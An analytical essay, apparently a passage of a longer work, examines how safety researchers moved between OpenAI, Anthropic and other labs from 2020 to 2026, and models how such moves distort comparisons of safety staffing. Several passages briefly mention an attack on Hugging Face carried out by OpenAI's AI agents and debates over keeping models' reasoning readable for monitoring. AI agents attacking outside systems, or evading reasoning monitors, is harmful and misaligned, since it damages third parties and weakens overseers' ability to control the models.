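Some of these people are hard to classify. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he took charge of all research and oversaw the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Mann helped build GPT-3, but his LinkedIn profile mentioned working groups on security and safety. Kaplan was a consultant, so he wasn't strictly on OpenAI's staff.

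Job titles are also a poor guide to what people cared about. Someone who feared catastrophe might have taken an engineering job at OpenAI because the company needed engineers, or because they hoped to influence how it used its models. People familiar with the company recall a substantial number of such employees, in many roles. The split could therefore have separated worried employees from less worried ones even if only a few of those who left were safety staff.

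### Why they left

In a statement quoted by Guo and colleagues, Dario Amodei says the founders all believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that this alone wouldn't give the models good values. They also trusted one another and wanted to work together. In February 2026, he said OpenAI talked a lot about developing AI the right way, but he wasn't convinced it was seriously committed to doing so, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*. By June, he was emphasizing trust, telling Bloomberg there was no point arguing with someone whose vision you didn't share and whom you didn't trust, as Mint reported.

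OpenAI's announcement mentioned no disagreement. It said that Amodei had always shared the company's goal of responsible AI and that his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman said in the announcement that making AI safer was "a company-wide priority." His statement doesn't directly contradict Amodei, who accepts that OpenAI talked about safety but doubts that it was sincere.

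量子位 reports that the exit talks between OpenAI and Amodei's group, which the group code-named "The Divorce," covered whether the two sides could criticize each other in public. If they agreed not to, their statements at the time would not reliably show why the group left. Amodei's recent statements aren't neutral either, because Anthropic now markets itself as the safer company.

A 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, republished by To Vima, describes years of fighting over power and credit as well as safety. Amodei felt that Altman played down his role. Amodei also kept Greg Brockman, the company's president, off the language-model project. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to do so he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

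Those demands suggest that the dispute was partly about who should be in charge. Safety could still have been a motive, since a researcher who thinks his boss is reckless might want more power to make the company safer. But Amodei might have stayed if Altman had accepted his terms, even without a change in how many people worked on safety.

### Microsoft's money and the plan to involve governments

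Another explanation is that the split came from differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times article that gave this account, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Exame, Amodei has called the story that his group rebelled against the Microsoft deal "false."

Amodei did object to parts of that deal. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Amodei wanted to make sure Microsoft couldn't block an acquisition of OpenAI, which was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't agree, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, which also draws on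 Roose's article. Amodei also disliked the decision to commercialize OpenAI's work.

These accounts are compatible if the Microsoft deal added to an existing conflict. Amodei's distrust began at least two years earlier. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from governments, and Hagey reports that Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei regarded selling it to Russia and China as close to treason and considered quitting.

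OpenAI disputes this part of the story. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. 龙 describes a planned auction of rights to the technology, citing five people with knowledge of it. In a December 2017 email, Amodei warned that the plan would intensify an arms race. The email is good evidence that he objected on safety grounds long before he left, though it doesn't show exactly what his colleagues were proposing.

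If people left because they feared catastrophe and thought OpenAI was careless, the split is an example of sorting, in which researchers choose an employer by its leaders' beliefs. If they left mainly out of loyalty to Amodei, they might have followed him to a lab with a different mission. The makeup of the group fits a mixture of the two motives. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 or on how models improve with size, as he had, and Hagey describes a circle of his allies at OpenAI known as "the pandas." But the founders' shared interest in safety went back years. Amodei and several coauthors, many of whom later joined him at OpenAI, had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he was at Google.

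### How founding a lab differs from joining one

Researchers choosing between existing labs can compare track records, but the people who left OpenAI in December 2020 to found Anthropic had only their plan and what they knew of each other to go on. In Besley and Ghatak's matching model, workers choose employers that already have missions, whereas Anthropic's founders chose their mission and their first colleagues together.

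During his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted companies focused on selling products with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and address AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. That wasn't a staffing target, and the group that left didn't match it, since it was made up of model builders with a few safety researchers. Such a team suited Anthropic's first publicly stated goal, quoted by Matuschak, of making research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems."

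A founding group can create a gap in safety staffing between two labs before anyone sets a safety budget. Suppose a lab has 150 employees, 15 of whom (10%) work on safety. Thirteen people, including three of the safety staff, leave to found a rival. The rival starts with 23% of its staff working on safety, while the old lab's share falls to 8.8% (12 of 137). Neither lab has decided to fund more or fewer safety posts, and together they still employ 15 safety staff. But someone comparing them a month later might conclude that the rival's leader was spending more on safety.

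Shares based on so few people are also unstable. If one more safety researcher joined the rival, its share would rise from 23% to 29%.

The founders planned whom to take, so some researchers may have stayed at OpenAI because nobody invited them. The alignment team's absence from the founding group could mean that its members preferred OpenAI, wanted to work elsewhere or never got an offer. It would be good evidence that they weren't looking for a more worried leader only if they preferred OpenAI.

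### What OpenAI lost and replaced

The split hurt OpenAI's interpretability research most. Chris Olah had led this research, and most of it stopped afterward, according to Jacob Hilton's 2022 post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Several members of Olah's team stayed, but most of them were no longer working on interpretability. If they moved to work outside safety, OpenAI's safety staff shrank by more than the number who resigned.

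Those who stayed also cast some doubt on the idea that researchers follow their mission. They could have tried to continue the same research under Olah at Anthropic, but they switched to a different subject at OpenAI. They may have liked OpenAI or disliked the risk of joining a startup, or Anthropic may not have had room for them.

OpenAI's main alignment team outside interpretability had seven members at the time of the split. By 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none had joined Anthropic. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, left in early 2021 to work independently. Other people concerned about safety left OpenAI for Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. These departures may have reduced OpenAI's safety staff, but they didn't add anyone to Anthropic's. Counting all of OpenAI's losses as moves to Anthropic would therefore exaggerate how many people chose Anthropic over OpenAI.

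OpenAI soon found a new leader for its alignment work in Jan Leike, who joined in 2021 and also left for Anthropic three years later. He had previously worked at DeepMind, so hiring him partly replaced OpenAI's loss but didn't add to the number of alignment researchers across the labs. A replacement share that counts only people from outside the labs would exclude him.

The company also hired Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo into a group within the policy team to study how AI might develop. They would count as replacements for Clark, Askell and Hernandez if safety staff included policy researchers, but not if it included only technical staff. By the time of Hilton's post, OpenAI had separate teams working on making its current models behave well and on alignment methods that might still work as models became more capable.

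So OpenAI quickly replaced the leader of its alignment work, but not its interpretability research. We can't calculate how many of the departing staff it replaced overall, because lists of the people who left are more complete than lists of those who joined. Well-known researchers' moves attract more attention, so a junior researcher hired in 2021 might not appear in any public account. The record therefore probably makes replacement look slower than it was.

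People who feared catastrophe still worked at OpenAI after the split. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* notes that people who joined for safety roles were more likely than other recruits to cite reducing existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity's future) as a major reason for joining. Some employees came to care about this risk after they arrived.

### Those who joined later

OpenAI employees who moved to Anthropic after its public launch in May 2021 faced a different choice from the founders. By then Anthropic had announced $124 million in funding, and applicants could judge its stated goal and see who worked there. Their moves are better evidence about how researchers choose between employers, though these employees had less influence on what kind of company Anthropic became. Joseph and Askell are in between, since they left OpenAI after Amodei but before the launch.

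Some people had left OpenAI before the split and later joined Anthropic. Counting them as having moved directly from OpenAI to Anthropic would overstate how many staff OpenAI lost because of the split.

The number of moves in 2021 and 2022 might also understate how many people wanted to go. According to 量子位, Amodei's group and OpenAI discussed during the exit talks how many employees the group could take and how long each company should avoid recruiting from the other. If they agreed on limits, some researchers who preferred Anthropic may have had to wait or go elsewhere. A rise in moves after the limits expired could look like growing distrust of OpenAI's leaders, even if researchers' opinions hadn't changed.

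### How much of Anthropic's safety share the split explains

In its first months, Anthropic's safety share depended almost entirely on who had left OpenAI, because the founding group made up most of its staff. If the thirteen people in the table had been its only staff and had kept doing the same kind of work, the share would have been between 15% and 23%, or 46% counting policy staff. But an engineer who moved into alignment research at Anthropic would raise its safety share without reducing OpenAI's.

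The founders' direct contribution to staffing shrank as the company grew. The highest count of those who left OpenAI is fifteen, which would have been 18% of Anthropic's staff when it had 85 employees and 5% when it had 300. Even if all fifteen were among the 119 safety staff in Olson's count of March 2026, the other 104 would have come later, through decisions about whom to hire. According to Guo and colleagues, Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year before deliberately slowing its hiring. He also said it had focused on senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast.

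The split put former OpenAI researchers in charge of a new lab, where they could fund safety posts and attract applicants who shared their concerns. OpenAI lost people who might have argued for a larger safety budget. The effect of Anthropic's leaders on safety hiring is therefore partly a result of their earlier choice to leave OpenAI. Comparing the two labs' later budgets can't separate the leaders' influence on hiring from the effect of their departure, because Anthropic wouldn't have had a budget without the split.

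A better estimate would need the number of people at OpenAI in December 2020 and how many of them worked on safety, to show whether safety staff were more likely to leave than their colleagues. If 10% of OpenAI's staff did safety work, two or three safety staff among the thirteen who left would be only slightly more than the one or two expected by chance. The estimate would also need the team, start date and previous employer of each of Anthropic's first 85 employees, to show whether the share working on safety rose or fell once the founders began hiring people they hadn't worked with before.

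## Where safety researchers have moved since 2024

Since 2024, several prominent safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose leader sounded more worried about AI risk than OpenAI's. But others left lab work altogether, and at least one moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. News coverage omits where many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 went.

### What to record about each move

News stories often mix up resignations, dismissals and changes of team. A useful record would have these details for every move:

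- the person's name
- their main work at the old employer and at the new one
- the dates they left and started again
- the employer they had immediately before the move
- the next employer, if there was one
- whether they resigned, lost the job or transferred to another team
- the reason they gave at the time, and the employer's version if it differs
- a published source for each detail

Recording only the immediately preceding employer excludes some well-known hires. Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI in 2024 to start an education company, so OpenAI lost no employee when he joined Anthropic in May 2026, although Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) treats the hire as a blow to OpenAI. He also went to work on pretraining, the large-scale training that gives Claude its core abilities, rather than safety.

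Andrea Vallone's move in January 2026 shows why the record needs to include a researcher's role both before and after a move. At OpenAI, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health struggles. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. If only alignment researchers are counted, Anthropic gains one and OpenAI loses none, but in a broader count of safety staff, OpenAI also loses one.

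The number of safety staff counted at each lab depends on the date of the count, because some people move twice. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025, he had joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. He would count as Anthropic staff in December 2024 but not in March 2025.

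Transfers can also shrink a safety team without anyone leaving the company, so a list of resignations would not include them. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models. In spring 2025, he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team there, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity, but it was no longer his main work. In July 2024, OpenAI had reassigned his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning.

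### OpenAI's departures in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI therefore lost fewer safety researchers than the team's dissolution might suggest.

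Goldman's main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April. He told her in August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, which would be a loss of nearly half.

Kokotajlo's estimate is rough. If the true figures were 28 and 17, the loss would be 39%, and if they were 32 and 15, it would be 53%. He was also a critic of OpenAI and had left the company four months earlier. In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI praised its safety record but gave no number. The estimate covers people concerned with future systems, so it leaves out staff who worked on the safety of current models. It also doesn't show how many new safety researchers OpenAI hired that year.

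OpenAI was growing fast at the same time. Obsolete's *End of an Era* puts its staff at 770 during the boardroom crisis of November 2023 and 1,700 nearly a year later. If 30 AGI safety staff had all stayed, growth alone would have cut their share of the total from 3.9% to 1.8%. With 16 people, the later share would be 0.9%. These figures assume that OpenAI hired no new AGI safety staff, which is unlikely.

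The table covers 15 people who left that year and whom the press either described as safety staff or linked to the safety departures. Most are in Goldman's article. Fortune (2024) adds Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Miles Brundage, who led a team studying the world's readiness for AGI, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in the autumn.

| Next step after OpenAI | People | Number | Share |
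|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jan Leike, John Schulman | 2 | 13% |
| Safe Superintelligence, a new lab he co-founded | Ilya Sutskever | 1 | 7% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Lilian Weng | 1 | 7% |
| Nonprofit or independent work | Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage | 2 | 13% |
| Reportedly dismissed, so not a choice to leave | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1 | 7% |
| Not given in Fortune's coverage | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov, William Saunders | 8 | 53% |

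Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab with a more concerned leader. Its share of the group is between 13% and 67%, depending on how many of the eight people in the last row went there. Most of the eight were technical researchers with skills Anthropic needed, so the true share is probably well above 13%. Public profiles and the author lists of later papers could show where they went.

Sutskever is harder to classify because he helped found his new lab, so he became a leader rather than choosing one to work for. Anthropic's founders present the same problem. Adding Sutskever would raise the range to between 20% and 73%.

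Of the six people who resigned and whose destinations are known, two went to Anthropic. Two others stopped working at AI labs, so no rival lab gained staff from their departure.

Even Leike and Schulman, who both left OpenAI for Anthropic, gave different reasons. Leike accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Schulman said in his announcement that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He may have been polite about a company he helped found, but if his account is accurate, he moved to a lab whose leader was more worried about AI risk without being dissatisfied with OpenAI's leader.

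Kokotajlo's reasons were closer to Leike's. He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and wasn't ready for the consequences. He had started to consider leaving before OpenAI's board fired and quickly reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. Three board members focused on AGI safety then lost their seats, and Kokotajlo felt that Altman and Greg Brockman had been "consolidating power" since. He suspected that others had left for similar reasons but said he couldn't speak for all of them. He described people "individually giving up," which doesn't sound like a rival recruiting them as a group.

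Fortune (2024) reported that, as Brundage left, OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and distributing its staff among other teams. The leaders of Superalignment, by contrast, resigned before the company dissolved their team. A record of moves should include the dates of reorganizations, because leaving after losing a team is a different choice from leaving a team that still exists.

### How exit agreements raised the cost of leaving

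Until May 2024, OpenAI gave many departing employees a strong reason not to explain why they left. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the company's exit agreement. The agreement forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to admit that it existed. Piper also reported, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

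A California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI told one former employee, who had refused to sign and sought legal advice, that it could stop him from selling his shares.

A departing employee could give up either the freedom to criticize or some chance of keeping the equity. The cheaper option sets the extra cost of leaving:

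extra cost of leaving = min(value of being free to criticize, equity × chance of losing it)

Suppose a departing researcher has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance she would lose all of it by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Refusing then has an expected cost of $200,000. If she values her freedom to criticize the company at $50,000, she signs and loses something worth $50,000 to her. If she values it at $500,000, she refuses and accepts the expected cost of $200,000.

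Someone who never planned to criticize OpenAI could sign the agreement and lose almost nothing, so it did little to deter a quiet move to Anthropic. It was a much stronger deterrent to leaving in protest. Staying only postponed the loss, since employees would face the same agreement if they left later.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms, which is strong evidence that he had the chance to know. OpenAI said it was changing its paperwork and releasing former employees from the harshest obligations. The threat could still have influenced people, because they had to decide what to do without knowing whether OpenAI would carry it out.

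The agreements also leave gaps in the record. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 without giving a reason may have had no complaint or one they couldn't mention. Kokotajlo declined to sign the extra confidentiality terms, which is one reason his account of that period is prominent. People who signed might have described the company differently.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2026

Vallone reports to Leike at Anthropic. Researchers choose managers and colleagues as well as chief executives. The Decoder doesn't give her reasons for moving, which could include Leike, Amodei's views, the work or her pay. Within weeks of her move, Dylan Scandinaro went from a safety team at Anthropic to OpenAI.

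Leike, Schulman, Vallone and Scandinaro are the clear cases of safety staff moving directly between OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of the four went to Anthropic. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, at least three would have gone to Anthropic 31% of the time, so these cases alone are weak evidence of a preference for Anthropic. Including the people whose destinations are unknown could make the evidence much stronger.

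In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, prepared to leave after a restructuring. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which research chief Mark Chen told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the newly titled vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research leader.

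The change might give safety staff more influence over how OpenAI builds models, or it might put them under a manager who is also responsible for speeding up research. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI since 2021 and stayed through the departures of 2024, so he was evidently willing to work for Altman for years. His exit removes one person from OpenAI's safety staff, but without knowing his reasons, we can't treat it as evidence that he wanted a leader who was more worried about AI risk.

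### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They worked on safety and alignment teams, and two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The fullest account of the firings is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking secret details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings.

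The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They also describe being told different things:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack. He says managers told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way but gave no details.
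- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups.
- Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. In a statement quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

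All three had wanted OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators used those notes to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. The researchers worried that new designs would let models think for longer without writing anything down. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising this concern.

In a statement of 9 October, OpenAI said its decisions to fire three safety researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It said the three had violated clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they described in their open letter. OpenAI agreed with them that the industry should keep models' reasoning open to monitoring,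 and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

The company's spokeswoman told the Journal that staff weren't approved to use the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She said the access to the executive's email wasn't itself a problem. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Greenblatt denied leaking anything to reporters.

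Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for raising concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it. People who had mishandled secrets would also have reasons to deny it. Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter, so a fair record of moves would list the reason for dismissal as disputed.

With these dismissals, OpenAI's leaders cut the company's safety staff by three people while saying they were concerned about AI. This is consistent with a genuine security problem, but it also shows that employers' decisions can change the number of safety staff without any researcher wanting to leave. Because OpenAI made the decision, the dismissals don't indicate what kind of leader the three researchers preferred.

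The moves of two of the three, Balesni and Korbak, are better evidence of researchers' preferences because both chose OpenAI after the public departures of 2024. They joined after co-leading a 2025 paper which argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Some researchers who worry about AI were therefore still willing to work for Altman, perhaps because they thought they could do more good there.

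The firings might change that. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Wang warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could also be fired. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. If more safety staff leave OpenAI in 2027, some may be leaving because of how it treats critics rather than what Altman says about catastrophe.

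### Leaving Anthropic

Anthropic has lost safety staff too, although a lab with a worried leader should find it easier to keep worried researchers. Schulman and Scandinaro left, as did Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team until February 2026.

Mrinank Sharma began his resignation letter by saying he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*. He then warned that "the world is in peril," and not only from AI or biological weapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises." He wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He hoped to study poetry, write, and move back to the United Kingdom.

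Some coverage presented Mrinank Sharma's resignation as a protest against Anthropic. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* says he faced those pressures within the company. In the fuller account, he also saw them in himself and in society. He seems to have left partly because of the company and partly because of the life he wanted. He didn't go to a lab with a more worried leader, and it isn't obvious that there was one.

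Later that month, Anthropic weakened one of the promises that had set it apart. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to halt development if Anthropic couldn't control the risks, but the company has removed it, according to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The new version took effect on 24 February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

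If researchers choose labs by their leaders' commitments, Anthropic should have lost some safety staff or applicants because of this change. The best-known departures aren't clear evidence of this. Sharma announced his resignation before the new policy took effect, although he might have known it was coming. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after only four months at Anthropic, so he had joined after the company dropped the pledge. Testing the effect would require the number of safety staff who left and the number of people who applied each month before and after February.

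Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says he joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, though it names no source. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish translation, he said many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly.

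Coxon's complaint was more about the race between labs than about Amodei's sincerity. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, so the conduct of OpenAI's agents contributed to a resignation at Anthropic.

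*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job after Coxon quit, even though they agreed about the danger, so that belief alone didn't determine where they worked.

A count of safety staff would miss Coxon, who trained models, Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic, and Max Schwarzer, who joined it from OpenAI, because none of them held a safety role. Leaving them out could understate how much beliefs influence where lab employees work, but that is a separate question from safety staffing, since their moves don't change the number of safety staff.

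### Why public resignations exaggerate disagreement

Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, whereas Candela's move from catastrophic risk to healthcare came out in a LinkedIn update weeks afterward. People who leave to make a point usually have more reason to tell the public than people who leave for more money, a better manager or a shorter commute, and reporters have little reason to write about these more ordinary departures.

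A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave their labs, 20 because they disagree with their leaders and 80 for other reasons. Half of the first group publicly explain why they left, which makes 10 cases. Only 5% of the second group do, which makes 4. Disagreement then accounts for 10 of the 14 public cases, or 71%, but only 20% of all departures.

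Agreements like OpenAI's have the opposite effect, lowering the share of public cases that involve disagreement. If they silenced all but 2 of the 20 people who disagreed, the public cases would include those 2 and 4 people who left for other reasons, so disagreement would account for 33%. If a company then stopped using such agreements, that share would rise to 71%, which would look like a surge in protest even if people kept leaving for the same reasons as before. OpenAI changed its agreements in May 2024, so comparing the reasons people gave before and after that date could be misleading.

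The reasons people give for leaving can also be incomplete. A researcher with several motives will probably emphasize the most principled one in public, and may believe it mattered most. Confidential interviews with everyone who left, including those who never posted anything, would come closest to a neutral account.

Counts of public resignations also leave out people who disagree but stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition calling for slower progress, in a year when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly signed open letters. Signers did not necessarily oppose their own leaders, and Amodei and Altman later endorsed the general idea. Still, far more lab employees seem to worry about the pace of AI than resign over it.

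Staying can make sense for someone with influence. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company toward supporting regulation, though OpenAI says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. An investor in the company told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety to keep their best researchers. If that is right, some leaders may profess more concern because their staff want them to.

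### What the ratios for engineers measure

Counting moves from employment profiles avoids the bias toward people who speak out. SignalFire, the venture capital firm that compared the labs' retention rates, reported in 2025 that 8 engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

These ratios are much more lopsided than the handful of named safety moves. But they cover engineers, most of whom probably don't do safety work, and SignalFire invests in young companies, so it has a business interest in a story about talent leaving big employers for a newer one. The ratios also depend on how large the labs are.

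Suppose a large lab has 3,000 engineers and a small one has 1,000, and their engineers have no preference between them. If 2% of the engineers at each lab move to the other each year, 60 go from the large lab to the small one and 20 go the other way. This 3-to-1 ratio comes entirely from the difference in the labs' sizes, but it makes the small lab look three times as attractive.

| Assumption | Large lab's engineers who move | Small lab's engineers who move | Ratio |
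|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of moving | 60 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 3 to 1 |
| The large lab also has three times as many openings | 60 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 1 to 1 |
| Engineers at the large lab are 2.7 times as likely to move | 160 (5.3%) | 20 (2%) | 8 to 1 |
| Engineers at the large lab are 3.7 times as likely to move | 220 (7.3%) | 20 (2%) | 11 to 1 |

The second row is a complication because a large lab usually has more jobs to offer as well as more people to lose, and the two effects can cancel. The 3 to 1 baseline makes sense when the smaller lab is growing so fast that it has about as many openings as the larger one. Anthropic may be close to this, since its staff roughly tripled in 2024.

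OpenAI had about three times as many staff as Anthropic in March 2026, by rough totals. If the same was true of their engineers in 2025, and SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio counts the engineers who moved, adjusting for size would make an engineer at OpenAI about 2.7 times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. If the ratio instead compares each engineer's chance of moving, it already accounts for size, and dividing it by three would understate the difference.

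A remaining preference of nearly 3 to 1 would still be substantial, but a ratio for all engineers can't show how much of it comes from Amodei's views on risk. Separate ratios for safety researchers and other engineers would help. If safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at a ratio of 8 to 1 and other engineers at 3 to 1, something about safety would probably be attracting the researchers. If both groups moved at the same ratio, Anthropic's general appeal would be the simpler explanation.

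## How moves between labs enlarge the gap in safety staff

When a safety researcher leaves one lab for another, the gap between the two safety teams changes by two people, because one lab gains a researcher and the other loses one. If the losing lab hires a replacement from elsewhere, the gap changes by one. A few moves to a lab whose leader is worried about AI risk can therefore make her look responsible for many more safety posts than she created.

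### The gap formula

Suppose the invented labs Alder and Birch each start with S safety staff. Alder's leader fears catastrophe, and Birch's leader doesn't. Three changes follow:

- Alder's leader creates D extra safety posts and fills them with people from outside both labs.
- M researchers move from Birch to Alder because they prefer its leader.
- Birch replaces a share r of those M researchers with people from outside both labs.

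Alder then has S + D + M safety staff. Birch has S − M + rM, which is the same as S − (1 − r)M. Subtracting Birch's staff from Alder's removes S and leaves:

gap = D + M + (1 − r)M = D + (2 − r)M

The table works this out for 50 safety staff at each lab, 10 extra posts and 10 moves.

| | Alder | Birch | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Alder fills 10 extra posts from outside | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
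| 10 researchers also move, and Birch replaces none | 70 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| 10 researchers also move, and Birch replaces half | 70 | 45 | 25 | 115 |
| 10 researchers also move, and Birch replaces all | 70 | 50 | 20 | 120 |

The effect of the leader's hiring is 10 in every row after the first. Crediting the whole gap to her hiring would overstate that effect threefold if Birch replaced nobody and twofold if it replaced everyone.

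The example assumes that both labs always have a post for any strong safety researcher who applies, so Alder's leader didn't need to create posts for the people who moved. If she did create them because she feared catastrophe, the researchers' arrival depended on her decision as well as theirs, and the formula can't determine how much each contributed.

Birch can also lose people who don't join Alder. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe safety-minded staff leaving for Anthropic or for new ventures, which concentrates safety expertise outside the largest lab. Each person who leaves for a new venture widens the gap between Birch and Alder by 1 − r. Of the six safety-linked people who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and whose destinations are known, two went to Anthropic and four went elsewhere. If OpenAI replaced none of them, their exits widened its gap with Anthropic by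 eight. Half of that increase came from the four who went elsewhere, so that half isn't evidence of the appeal of Anthropic's leaders.

A researcher may also leave one lab months before joining another. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces noncompete clauses that bar some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025). A rival may therefore gain a researcher up to a year after Google DeepMind loses one, which gives Google DeepMind time to hire a replacement. A staff count taken in between would miss the rival's gain.

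### Why Birch stops being a fair comparison

People compare Alder with Birch to estimate how many safety staff Alder would have under an unworried leader. The comparison works only if Alder's leader has no effect on Birch's staffing. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one member of a comparison changes the other.

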